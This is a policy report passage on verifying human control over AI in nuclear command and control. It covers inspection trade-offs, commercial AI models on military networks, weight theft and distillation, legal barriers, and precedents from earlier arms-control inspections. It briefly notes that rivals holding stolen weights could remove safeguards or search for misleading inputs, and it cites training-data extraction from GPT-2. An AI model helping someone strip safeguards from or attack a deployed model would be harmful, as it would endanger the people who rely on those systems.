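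States can do without inspectors if their satellites and spies can already detect violations well enough. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked this way, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. Governments also make agreements that nobody checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The promises about AI in nuclear command also have none.

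### Warning software and the order system compared

How much secrecy a government must give up for verification depends on how closely inspectors have to look and which other secrets they will find in the same place.

Most of the evidence inspectors would need from warning software is itself secret. To check that the neural network does only its declared job, they would have to see its inputs and outputs. Those records also show how small an object the radars can detect, where satellite coverage has gaps, and which tracks the software dismisses as false.

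The order system is a short program with one narrow job. Inspectors can check that it works without learning the launch codes, because the host can load dummy codes for the test. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An order system designed on this principle stays nearly as secure after a rival reads its code. But an older system may also depend on keeping its design secret, and its owner may not know how much it does.

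The following figures are invented, but show how the inequality can give different answers for two parts of the same system.

| Quantity | Warning software | Order system |
|---|---|---|
| G, the gain from cheating | 15 | 21 |
| L, the loss if caught | 30 | 30 |
| N = G / L | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| E(d), what the inspecting state could get by exploiting its knowledge | 40 + 100d | 40 + 40d |
| R, what the host could get by expelling inspectors and cheating | 30 | 30 |
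| V, the total value of the deal | 100 | 100 |
| S, the largest d for which E(d) + R ≤ V | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Is N ≤ S? | No | Yes |

The order system needs a higher chance of detection because launching without a person is the more serious violation. A deal is still possible because each step towards openness reveals less. But the margin is narrow. If the visit also revealed the command post's location, E(d) might rise to 40 + 60d. S would then fall to 0.50 and the deal would fail.

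Nobody can measure these quantities for a real state. In the model, both sides know them, but a real government relies on estimates from its own military, which may have other reasons to keep foreigners out. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership concluded in the mid-1980s that its generals opposed missile inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The leadership overruled the generals, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included on-site inspection. A claim that inspection would endanger the country can therefore be sincere, exaggerated or a cover for embarrassment, and outsiders have trouble telling which.

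### Why AI makes the trade-off worse

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two properties to find which pose the problem most severely. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors have to look more closely to detect a violation when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated, inspectors who look at one use learn about many others.

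Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They call this combination a "dead zone" and place five cases in it: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. They find only one arms control agreement among these cases, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

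The main example is a ban on anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet side wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans insisted it was not one but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help, but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

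Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to limit. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but the two countries agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe add that missiles had become easier to recognise, since armies now put them in hardened silos while civilian rockets still launched from large open sites. Neither change has an obvious equivalent for software, because better cameras do not help and military AI increasingly comes from the same models as civilian AI.

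Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because signs of military purpose would lie deep in the source code, which governments would refuse to show for fear of exposing other forces or commercial products. Their argument is convincing for parts 2 and 3 of the example system, where a general-purpose language model could summarise either warnings or invoices. It is less convincing for the order system, which contains no AI and has one use. The order system resembles a uranium enrichment plant in having few uses, though a plant can serve either civilian or military ends. Many countries have accepted international inspectors at such plants.

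The comparison has limits. Vaynman and Volpe exclude communication and cryptographic systems from their data because these are not weapons, so they have not tested their theory on nuclear command systems. Inspecting a command system also exposes part of the nuclear deterrent, whereas inspectors at a civilian enrichment plant learn little about how the host would fight a war.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict behaviour instead of capabilities, because behaviour is easier for outsiders to observe. They accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Such a late response may be tolerable when a state interferes with a satellite, but it makes little sense for a machine that launches nuclear weapons.

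### Why states wait

If inspection becomes harder once AI is installed, governments have an incentive to agree on limits early, but they seldom do. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites political scientist Justin Canfil's "The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies" (2026) on states' desire to stay flexible while a technology is new.

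*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, working paper revised May 2026) attributes the delay to secrecy. A leading state hides its work so that others cannot copy it. Its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually close to deployment or already in use, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that have reason to think their lead will be short.

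Canfil tests his argument on two little-known technologies, weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea, and on data about early agreements since 1850. The argument suggests that secrecy hinders verification in two ways: it keeps the leading state from seeing that it would benefit from a deal before a system exists, and it makes inspection risky afterward.

The promise of human control is a partial exception. Governments gave up little by making it, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has built the machines they disavowed, but accepting inspectors would expose systems they already use.

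Perry World House considers the obstacles to agreements on new technology real but often overstated. Militaries adopt AI more slowly than companies improve it, and the pace of adoption is what matters. An agreement reached now would therefore apply to systems that will remain unsettled for years. If so, governments still have time to design new command systems with inspection in mind, though whether they want to is a political matter.

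### What the nuclear powers have said

Resolution 80/23 did not propose inspections, so the reasons governments gave for their votes on it are only indirect evidence of their views on inspection.

According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), the United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to NC3. Russia said it was premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Neither explanation mentions secrecy, at least in the paper's summary.

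The United States gave a blunter reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association, it warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". This objection to outside authority over AI would presumably apply to an international inspectorate.

American doubts about inspection date back to the early Cold War. In 1951 the CIA reported that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. Coe and Vaynman recount that in the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then decided that it could not accept them at home.

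Russia has objected to inspections on explicitly military grounds. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he told the Russian parliament that it was absurd for the West to ask to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine attack them. His argument assumes that what inspectors learn could reach the people who choose targets, which is the danger that E(d) represents.

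Britain and France have fewer warheads and keep most of them on submarines, whose safety depends on nobody knowing where they are. Inspectors could endanger a submarine without boarding it at sea, because the system that sends its orders could reveal when and how it receives them.

Mennesson and Harjani write that China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states. China has long preferred to be open about its intentions, above all its 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but cautious about revealing how many weapons it has and where they are. It has several hundred warheads while the United States has several thousand, so its deterrent depends on fewer weapons surviving a first strike. The same information about a command post or communications link could therefore do more damage to China than to rivals with larger arsenals. Vaynman and Volpe observe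 that China seems unwilling to consider arms control at all until it has caught up with the United States.

India and Pakistan also abstained. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and disclose information about them. India supports human control in principle. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but calls for upgrading the command system to keep pace with China and Pakistan.

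Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists no explanation of vote from Israel or North Korea. Israel could hardly admit inspectors to a nuclear command system without confirming that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2009. A law it passed in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

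The trade-off does not explain all of these positions. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before they can solve the technical problem of sharing evidence safely, and that they do not seem open to one. A better inspection method would not persuade a government that objects to any outside say over its AI, but it would make it harder for that government to cite security as its reason for refusing.

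### How secrecy can harm the state that keeps it

A state that hides its command software also hides whether a person makes the decision to launch. A rival that cannot rule out automated launch may keep its own missiles ready to fire at shorter notice, prepare to destroy the other side's command posts before they can send an order, or automate its own response. Each of these steps makes the secretive state less safe. According to ORF, non-nuclear states make a related argument that the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself looks threatening to others, gets worse because nobody can verify how far AI has entered nuclear systems.

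Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. Senior American officials took this as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. A study by Gregory Koblentz found ample evidence that Saddam feared for his life, and no evidence for the common explanation that he was bluffing to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman rely on his study to reject that explanation. Saddam had reason to be afraid, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

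Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and there would have been no war, if openness had not threatened Iraq's security. That is hard to know, since Washington also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. But the case shows that secrecy and openness can both endanger the same government.

In the 1960s, West Germany judged that international nuclear inspections were worth the risk. Its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also expected inspections to show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. The military risk was acceptable because inspectors in civilian reactors would learn little about the army, as Vaynman and Volpe point out. A nuclear-armed state that opened its command system to inspectors would reassure its rivals in a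 similar way, but at greater risk to its military security.

Some governments may want their rivals to fear automatic retaliation, but the threat can deter only rivals who know about it. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret during the Cold War, so it could not deter an American leader who had never heard of it.

Coe and Vaynman assume that any state will already have disclosed whatever information would help it. If they are right, a nuclear power that has kept its promise of human control but shows no evidence of it must expect to lose more than it gains from disclosure. That would change if the state could show that a person authorises every launch without revealing where the command post is, how fast it reacts or which errors its software contains.

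## What could an inspection reveal about a country's AI companies?

An inspection of a nuclear command system could expose a company's secrets as well as the state's. If the system's decision support runs on a commercial language model, foreign inspectors would come close to a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and that companies in their own country would like to copy. A government could accept the military risk of an inspection and still face objections from its AI industry.

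### Commercial models on military networks

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the American AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

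In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their systems on classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) also lists Oracle. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

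Anthropic was missing from the May list. It had insisted on contract terms to keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, because the leading company can change from month to month. A model that inspectors examined in spring could therefore be replaced by autumn with one from a different company, which would have its own secrets to protect.

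None of these contracts shows that a commercial language model runs inside NC3. One of the closer public examples is Rhombus Power, an American company with a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform that supports strategic decisions. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, the company also tracks North Korean missile launches for a government it has not named. Commercial models could also enter NC3 indirectly. The Pentagon's plan to connect data from all its forces includes work on NC3, as Help Net Security notes, so a model bought for conventional operations could end up supplying information to nuclear commanders.

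The Chinese side is harder to document. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published for anyone to download.

Ordinary customers use an AI company's model over the internet, while the weights, which the company keeps secret, stay on its own servers. A classified network cut off from the internet cannot reach those servers, so a copy of the weights has to run on machines inside the network. An inspector in a command centre might therefore be physically closer to the weights than any commercial customer is.

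### What a rival could take

| Asset | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, retrain it for other purposes, remove its safeguards, and search for inputs that mislead it |
| Source code for training and running the model | Copy techniques that make training cheaper or answers faster, and find security flaws |
| Training data | Train its own model on the same material, and learn what the military collects |
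| Test methods | Train a model to pass the tests, and look for failures that the company does not test for |
| Chip and data-centre configuration | Copy the layout, estimate how much computing the company can do, and choose targets for sabotage |

These would not all be in one place. In the example system, the language model in part 3 needs its weights and the software that runs them, but the training code and most of the training data would stay with the company that made it. Inspectors would see those only if the agreement let them trace the model back to that company. Checking the order system, which contains no AI, would not expose any AI company.

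A model's weights can reveal some of its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early language model, by having it generate text. Some of the passages included people's names and telephone numbers. If a military had retrained a commercial model on its own intelligence reports, a copy of the weights could reveal fragments of those reports as well as the company's work.

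Computer equipment is sensitive for a different reason in China. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, although it has since loosened some limits. A Chinese company that had obtained banned chips would not want American inspectors to read the labels on its servers, even if the model running on them did exactly what China had declared.

### Why copied weights are worse than a factory visit

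Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product. A visitor to a missile factory may learn how workers cast the fuel or weld the casing, but to use that knowledge, the visitor's country still has to build a factory, buy materials and train people, which takes years.

Model weights can also be copied quickly. Kimi K2, a published model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in under fifteen minutes. A thief who copied a model this size would then need one or two servers with high-end chips to run it, and many more to offer it to the public. A company whose model was stolen could not undo the loss by changing a password or fixing an error, because the stolen copy would keep working.

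A model's weights lose value as better models appear, and stealing them does not reveal how to train the next one. A year-old model might be worth little to a commercial rival but could be worth much more to a foreign military that wanted to mislead the model, as long as the host still used it in decision support.

A rival can also learn a lot from a model without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but the large American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of accounts to avoid detection (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House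 accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*).

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the accusation that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and claimed they had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025.

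China's commerce ministry answered that distillation is a normal technique, that American companies have also distilled Chinese models, and that Washington was using its security agencies to interfere in ordinary business, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives some support for the second claim, citing a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Kimi's weights are public, though, while the American companies keep theirs closed and prohibit copying in their terms of use. Both governments could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether distillation is theft.

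The dispute matters for inspections because testing a model means collecting its answers. If inspectors asked the language model in the example system 5,000 questions and got answers of 1,000 words each, they would collect roughly seven million tokens, less than one per cent of what the American agencies say the Chinese companies took. That would not be enough to reproduce the model, but a small sample can still be valuable if it shows how the model reasons. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions, along with a Google model's reasoning steps and answers, and the result beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that distillers mostly want such reasoning steps. A host could reduce the risk by showing inspectors only the final answers.

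### The F-35 code

Governments have faced similar choices over ordinary software. In November 2009 the United States refused to give the source code of its F-35 fighter to any of the eight countries that had helped pay to develop it. Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, confirmed this to Reuters, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*.

Britain had contributed $2 billion to the F-35, more than any other partner, and had threatened in 2006 to cancel its order unless it could maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American help. George W. Bush and Tony Blair then agreed that Britain would keep "operational sovereignty" over its jets. Three years later, instead of sharing the software code, the Pentagon offered to have an American facility, probably at an air base in Florida, change the software and send new versions to every country that flew the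 aircraft. These details come from a Reuters story that a Korean blogger, TRENT (2009), reposted in *미국, F-35 JSF Software Code 공유불가*. Two weeks later, according to another Reuters story that TRENT reposted, Britain's defence ministry said it was still confident of getting the data it needed.

The United States' refusal to show this code to its closest ally is strong evidence that governments will not transfer military code, and it is hard to imagine the United States handing nuclear command software to Russia or China. The refusal is weaker evidence that governments would never let anyone look at such code, because the partners were asking for more than an inspector would need. They wanted to keep the code and change it for decades, while an inspector could answer a narrow question in a supervised room and leave without a copy.

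The F-35 also shows that a government may not be free to open software it has paid for. Host (2019) reported that a dispute between the Pentagon and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, over the intellectual property in nine algorithms was delaying a simulator that the programme needed before full-rate production. A state that promised inspectors access to a contractor's model could have the same problem unless its contract allowed inspections.

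### ArcSight and the disclosure rule

A closer precedent is ArcSight, software that collects activity records from across a computer network and alerts analysts to signs of an attack. The Pentagon used it to guard the classified network SIPRNet. In 2016 its owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, let the Russian company Echelon review the source code on behalf of a Russian defence agency, to get ArcSight certified for sale to the Russian state. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed the review.

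HPE said such reviews took place at one of its research centres outside Russia, under close supervision, and that no code left the building. Arms inspectors might well work under similar conditions. Several security experts told Reuters that a reviewer could still spot and remember weaknesses. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the company found vulnerabilities in half of the software it examined. Echelon's president said he had to report vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting permission.

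Reuters found nobody who knew of a hack that resulted from the review. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a successful intruder would have kept quiet. One of the experts also pointed out that attackers would have had to get past firewalls and other defences before using a flaw in ArcSight.

Any weakness the Russians found in ArcSight would work against every customer, not just the Pentagon, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier observed in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians*. A commercial language model would pose the same risk, since a rival that learned how to mislead the copy in a command post could try the method on banks and hospitals that use the same model.

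HPE had not told the Pentagon's network agency about the review, and military contracts did not specifically require it to. In a letter that month, Senator Jeanne Shaheen (2017) asked the defence secretary whether suppliers had to disclose such reviews and warned that showing the code could pass valuable intellectual property to Russian competitors.

The following year Congress included section 1655 in the defence act for 2019. It bars the Pentagon from using certain products, including information technology and weapon systems, unless the supplier discloses three things:

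- whether it has let a foreign government review code that it developed specially for the Pentagon, or has an obligation to do so;
- whether it has let governments on a list of countries of concern review the source code of any product the Pentagon uses, or has an obligation to do so;
- whether it holds or has sought an export licence for information technology that contains such specially developed code.

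The first two disclosures cover activity since August 2013. The Pentagon did not propose detailed regulations until November 2024, in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024). The proposed rule would cover commercial products as well but exempt open-source software. The Pentagon estimated that it would affect about 4,100 suppliers a year. The draft went further than Congress had because it covered reviews by any foreign person or government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024).

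Section 1655 does not forbid foreign reviews, but if the defence secretary considers a disclosed review risky, he must take the steps he thinks appropriate to reduce the risk, and he may attach conditions to the contract. A treaty inspection of a supplier's code would probably count as a review by a foreign government. A company that cooperated with inspectors at its own government's request might have to report this as a security concern and could lose business as a result. An inspection agreement would have to protect suppliers from that outcome.

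### What the law allows

Under the American Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, a company that lets a foreigner inspect controlled source code has exported it, even if the foreigner never leaves the United States. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations apply a similar rule to military technology, and American policy is to refuse licences for China and Russia.

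The rules for weights have been less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American licensing rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Weights that a contractor has adapted for a weapon system could still fall under the arms regulations.

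Trade-secret law creates other obstacles. An American official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government might owe compensation if an inspection destroyed their value. A company also has to take reasonable steps to keep information secret or it loses legal protection. It would want inspectors to sign confidentiality agreements for this reason, but it would have little hope of enforcing one against a foreign government.

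In China, the law on state secrets covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence, and passing state secrets to foreigners is a crime. Obtaining or providing trade secrets for foreign organisations has also been a crime since 2021. China also controls exports of listed technologies. In 2020 it added certain recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok. A Chinese AI company could not invite American inspectors on its own initiative, even if it wanted to show that its model was harmless.

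These are national laws, so the governments that made them can create exceptions. Congress did so in 1998 to let international inspectors into American chemical plants. An inspection agreement would need similar legislation, which would give companies a chance to lobby against it.

The source code bans in two trade agreements do not forbid treaty inspections. If they did, they would be a more serious barrier, because a government cannot rewrite a trade agreement alone. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, an agreement among countries mostly around the Pacific, forbids members to demand source code from another member's companies as a condition for importing, selling or using their software. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has a similar ban that also covers algorithms expressed in the code.

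Both articles stop a government from making a foreign company show its code as a condition of selling in the country, which is roughly the condition Russia set for HPE. A state that opens its own command system to inspection under an arms agreement sets no such condition. Even if it required a foreign supplier to accept inspections, it would do so as a buyer, and the digital-trade chapters of both agreements exclude government procurement.

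Both agreements have further exceptions. The CPTPP article covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The USMCA article lets regulators obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection if they protect it from disclosure. Both agreements also allow members to take measures they consider necessary for their essential security. In any case, Britain is the only nuclear-armed member of the CPTPP and the United States is the only one in the USMCA, so these articles create no obligations between nuclear-armed states.

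The articles could matter if inspectors wanted to trace a model back to its maker. If Britain required a Canadian AI company to give access to the source code of its ordinary commercial product before selling it there, Canada could object under the CPTPP, and Britain would have to rely on the security exception. Lawyers could also argue about whether model weights count as source code, since neither article mentions them.

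### Commercial risk, protectionism and pretext

An AI company has a strong commercial reason to object to foreigners copying the weights of a closed model, because the loss would be large and permanent. Its objection is much weaker if the weights are already public, or if it already shows the same code to foreign customers. Reuters and Fortune (2017) reported that Cisco and SAP agreed to Russian source-code reviews to sell their products, while Symantec refused and McAfee later did too. Symantec's chief executive said he feared for the security of its products. The split suggests that some companies will accept the risk of a supervised review if it lets them make enough sales. A treaty inspection does not open a new market to companies, so a government may have to pay them.

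Protectionism aims instead to keep competitors weak. Defense Industry Daily noted that the F-35 arrangement left open whether Lockheed Martin could stall upgrades that would help rival products. Stalling them would have helped Lockheed but done nothing to protect the code from enemies. The distillation dispute is harder to classify. The American agencies warn of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is both a commercial and a security interest, and China's ministry has a commercial interest in defending a technique that Chinese companies use.

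The Arms Control Association links the US vote against the UN resolutions on military AI to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would hold them back. American drug companies had a similar influence earlier, when they helped turn the US government against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Either side could also use a legitimate concern as a pretext. A host that wants to hide a forbidden connection could say that it is protecting its supplier's trade secrets. An inspecting state could use concern about nuclear weapons as an excuse to look at a competitor's technology. Russia said it wanted to check American products for hidden spying tools, a reasonable concern, but Shaheen accused it of using national security to justify far-reaching demands for source code.

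Outsiders can learn something about a government's motives by narrowing their request. Suppose that inspectors of the example system agree not to see the weights and ask only to trace the cables between the language model and the order system. The model's maker would lose nothing, so a host that still refused on commercial grounds would not be believable, though it might have a sound military reason, such as hiding the location of the command post.

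### How commercial origin can help

Perry World House argues that private companies make agreements easier in one respect. Standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement without revealing a classified programme. AI companies publish reports on how they tested their main models, and outside researchers test them too. Two rival governments could agree on a public test of, for example, how often a model invents facts in a summary, and each could run it on its own system. The results would be useful for safety but less useful for checking compliance, because the military version of a model may differ from the public one in its training, instructions and safeguards.

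Some of the models the Pentagon is buying are open. Its agreement with the chip company Nvidia centres on the Nemotron models, whose internal design anyone can examine, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. If the example system used an open model without changes, the host could let inspectors compare the installed weights with the public copy without revealing any company's secrets. The inspectors could also study the model in their own country for as long as they liked. An open model would therefore be easier to verify, but it would also be easier to attack, because a rival could study it to find ways to mislead it.

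Commercial suppliers also leave evidence outside the military. The Intercept obtained its contract papers under American freedom-of-information law, and the public knows about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because the company refused its terms and went to court. Such evidence could help foreign governments check a declared list of AI models. However, it is incomplete because officials heavily redacted many of the papers. It also gives China an advantage, because Chinese companies are much less likely to sue their own military or publish its contracts.

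## How have earlier treaties protected secrets during inspections?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year a nuclear test ban should allow, so they settled for a treaty without any. Since then governments have let foreign inspectors into chemical plants, uranium enrichment plants and missile bases, all of which held secrets the inspectors did not need to know. They protected these secrets mostly through managed access, a set of rules that lets the host cover, restrict or replace what inspectors see, as long as the inspectors can still determine whether the host is complying.

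### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that members comply. A plant that makes flame retardants may also be able to make ingredients for nerve agents, so inspectors want to know which chemicals are on site and where they go, but the plant's owner wants to keep its catalysts, process temperatures and customers secret.

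Routine inspections cover plants that members have declared, and before the pandemic there were about 240 a year. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it, by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours.

Inspectors could therefore turn up at a military site that has nothing to do with chemistry. To protect such sites, the convention lets the host of a challenge inspection:

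- remove secret papers and cover equipment, stocks and displays;
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data;
- limit chemical analysis to whether substances relevant to the treaty are present;
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. For example, if it keeps a room locked, it could offer a sample from the room's waste pipe.

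The rule about computers makes the convention an awkward model for inspecting nuclear command systems, because much of the evidence in a command post is on the computers. The convention's drafters expected the evidence to be in tanks and pipes, so inspectors lost little when the host switched off the screens.

Under the convention's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It classifies what it holds, limits access to staff who need it, and makes them sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A special commission considers disputes over leaks. But the OPCW is not liable if its staff break the rules, so a company could lose a valuable formula and have no claim against it.

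Chemical companies helped to shape these rules. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators during the 1980s, and companies in several countries opened their plants for trial inspections. British officials held practice challenge inspections at their own military sites and found that they could answer most questions without revealing much. Much of managed access comes from that experience. The industry also had commercial reasons to help, since it wanted to distance itself from poison gas and the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The association lobbied the US Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997.

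Congress then limited the inspections the United States had agreed to. The 1998 law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, although some had strong suspicions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Syria used chemical weapons, failed to comply with inspections and lost some of its rights as a member. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of having a secret programme but did not demand a challenge inspection, even though its officials had done much to design the procedure. An accuser takes a risk, because an inspection that finds nothing helps the accused. The host also has time to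 clean up, since up to four and a half days can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. The evidence that managed access works comes from routine visits and exercises, because nobody has tried it on a host that another government had formally accused of cheating.

### Biological weapons and the rejection of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that changing the text would not be enough to save it. He argued that the protocol would do little to catch violators and would put national security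 and confidential business information at risk.

Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concerns about proprietary information. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits, but these concerns were one reason among several. The government also had its own secrets. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed classified American biodefence projects, including a CIA copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Inspectors would probably have asked about such projects, and the United States might have struggled to show that they were defensive.

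The drug companies also had more to lose than the chemical companies. A chemist can test for a nerve agent without learning much about a plant's ordinary products, but biologists have no equally simple test, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax, and many dangerous microbes occur in nature. A sample can even give away the product itself, because a thief who takes a few cells of a company's production strain can grow more. An AI company worried about theft of its model weights is in a similar position.

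### The IAEA and the covered centrifuges

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. For decades its inspectors focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

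In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Under Article 7, the host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, or meet safety and security requirements. The arrangements must still allow the agency to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

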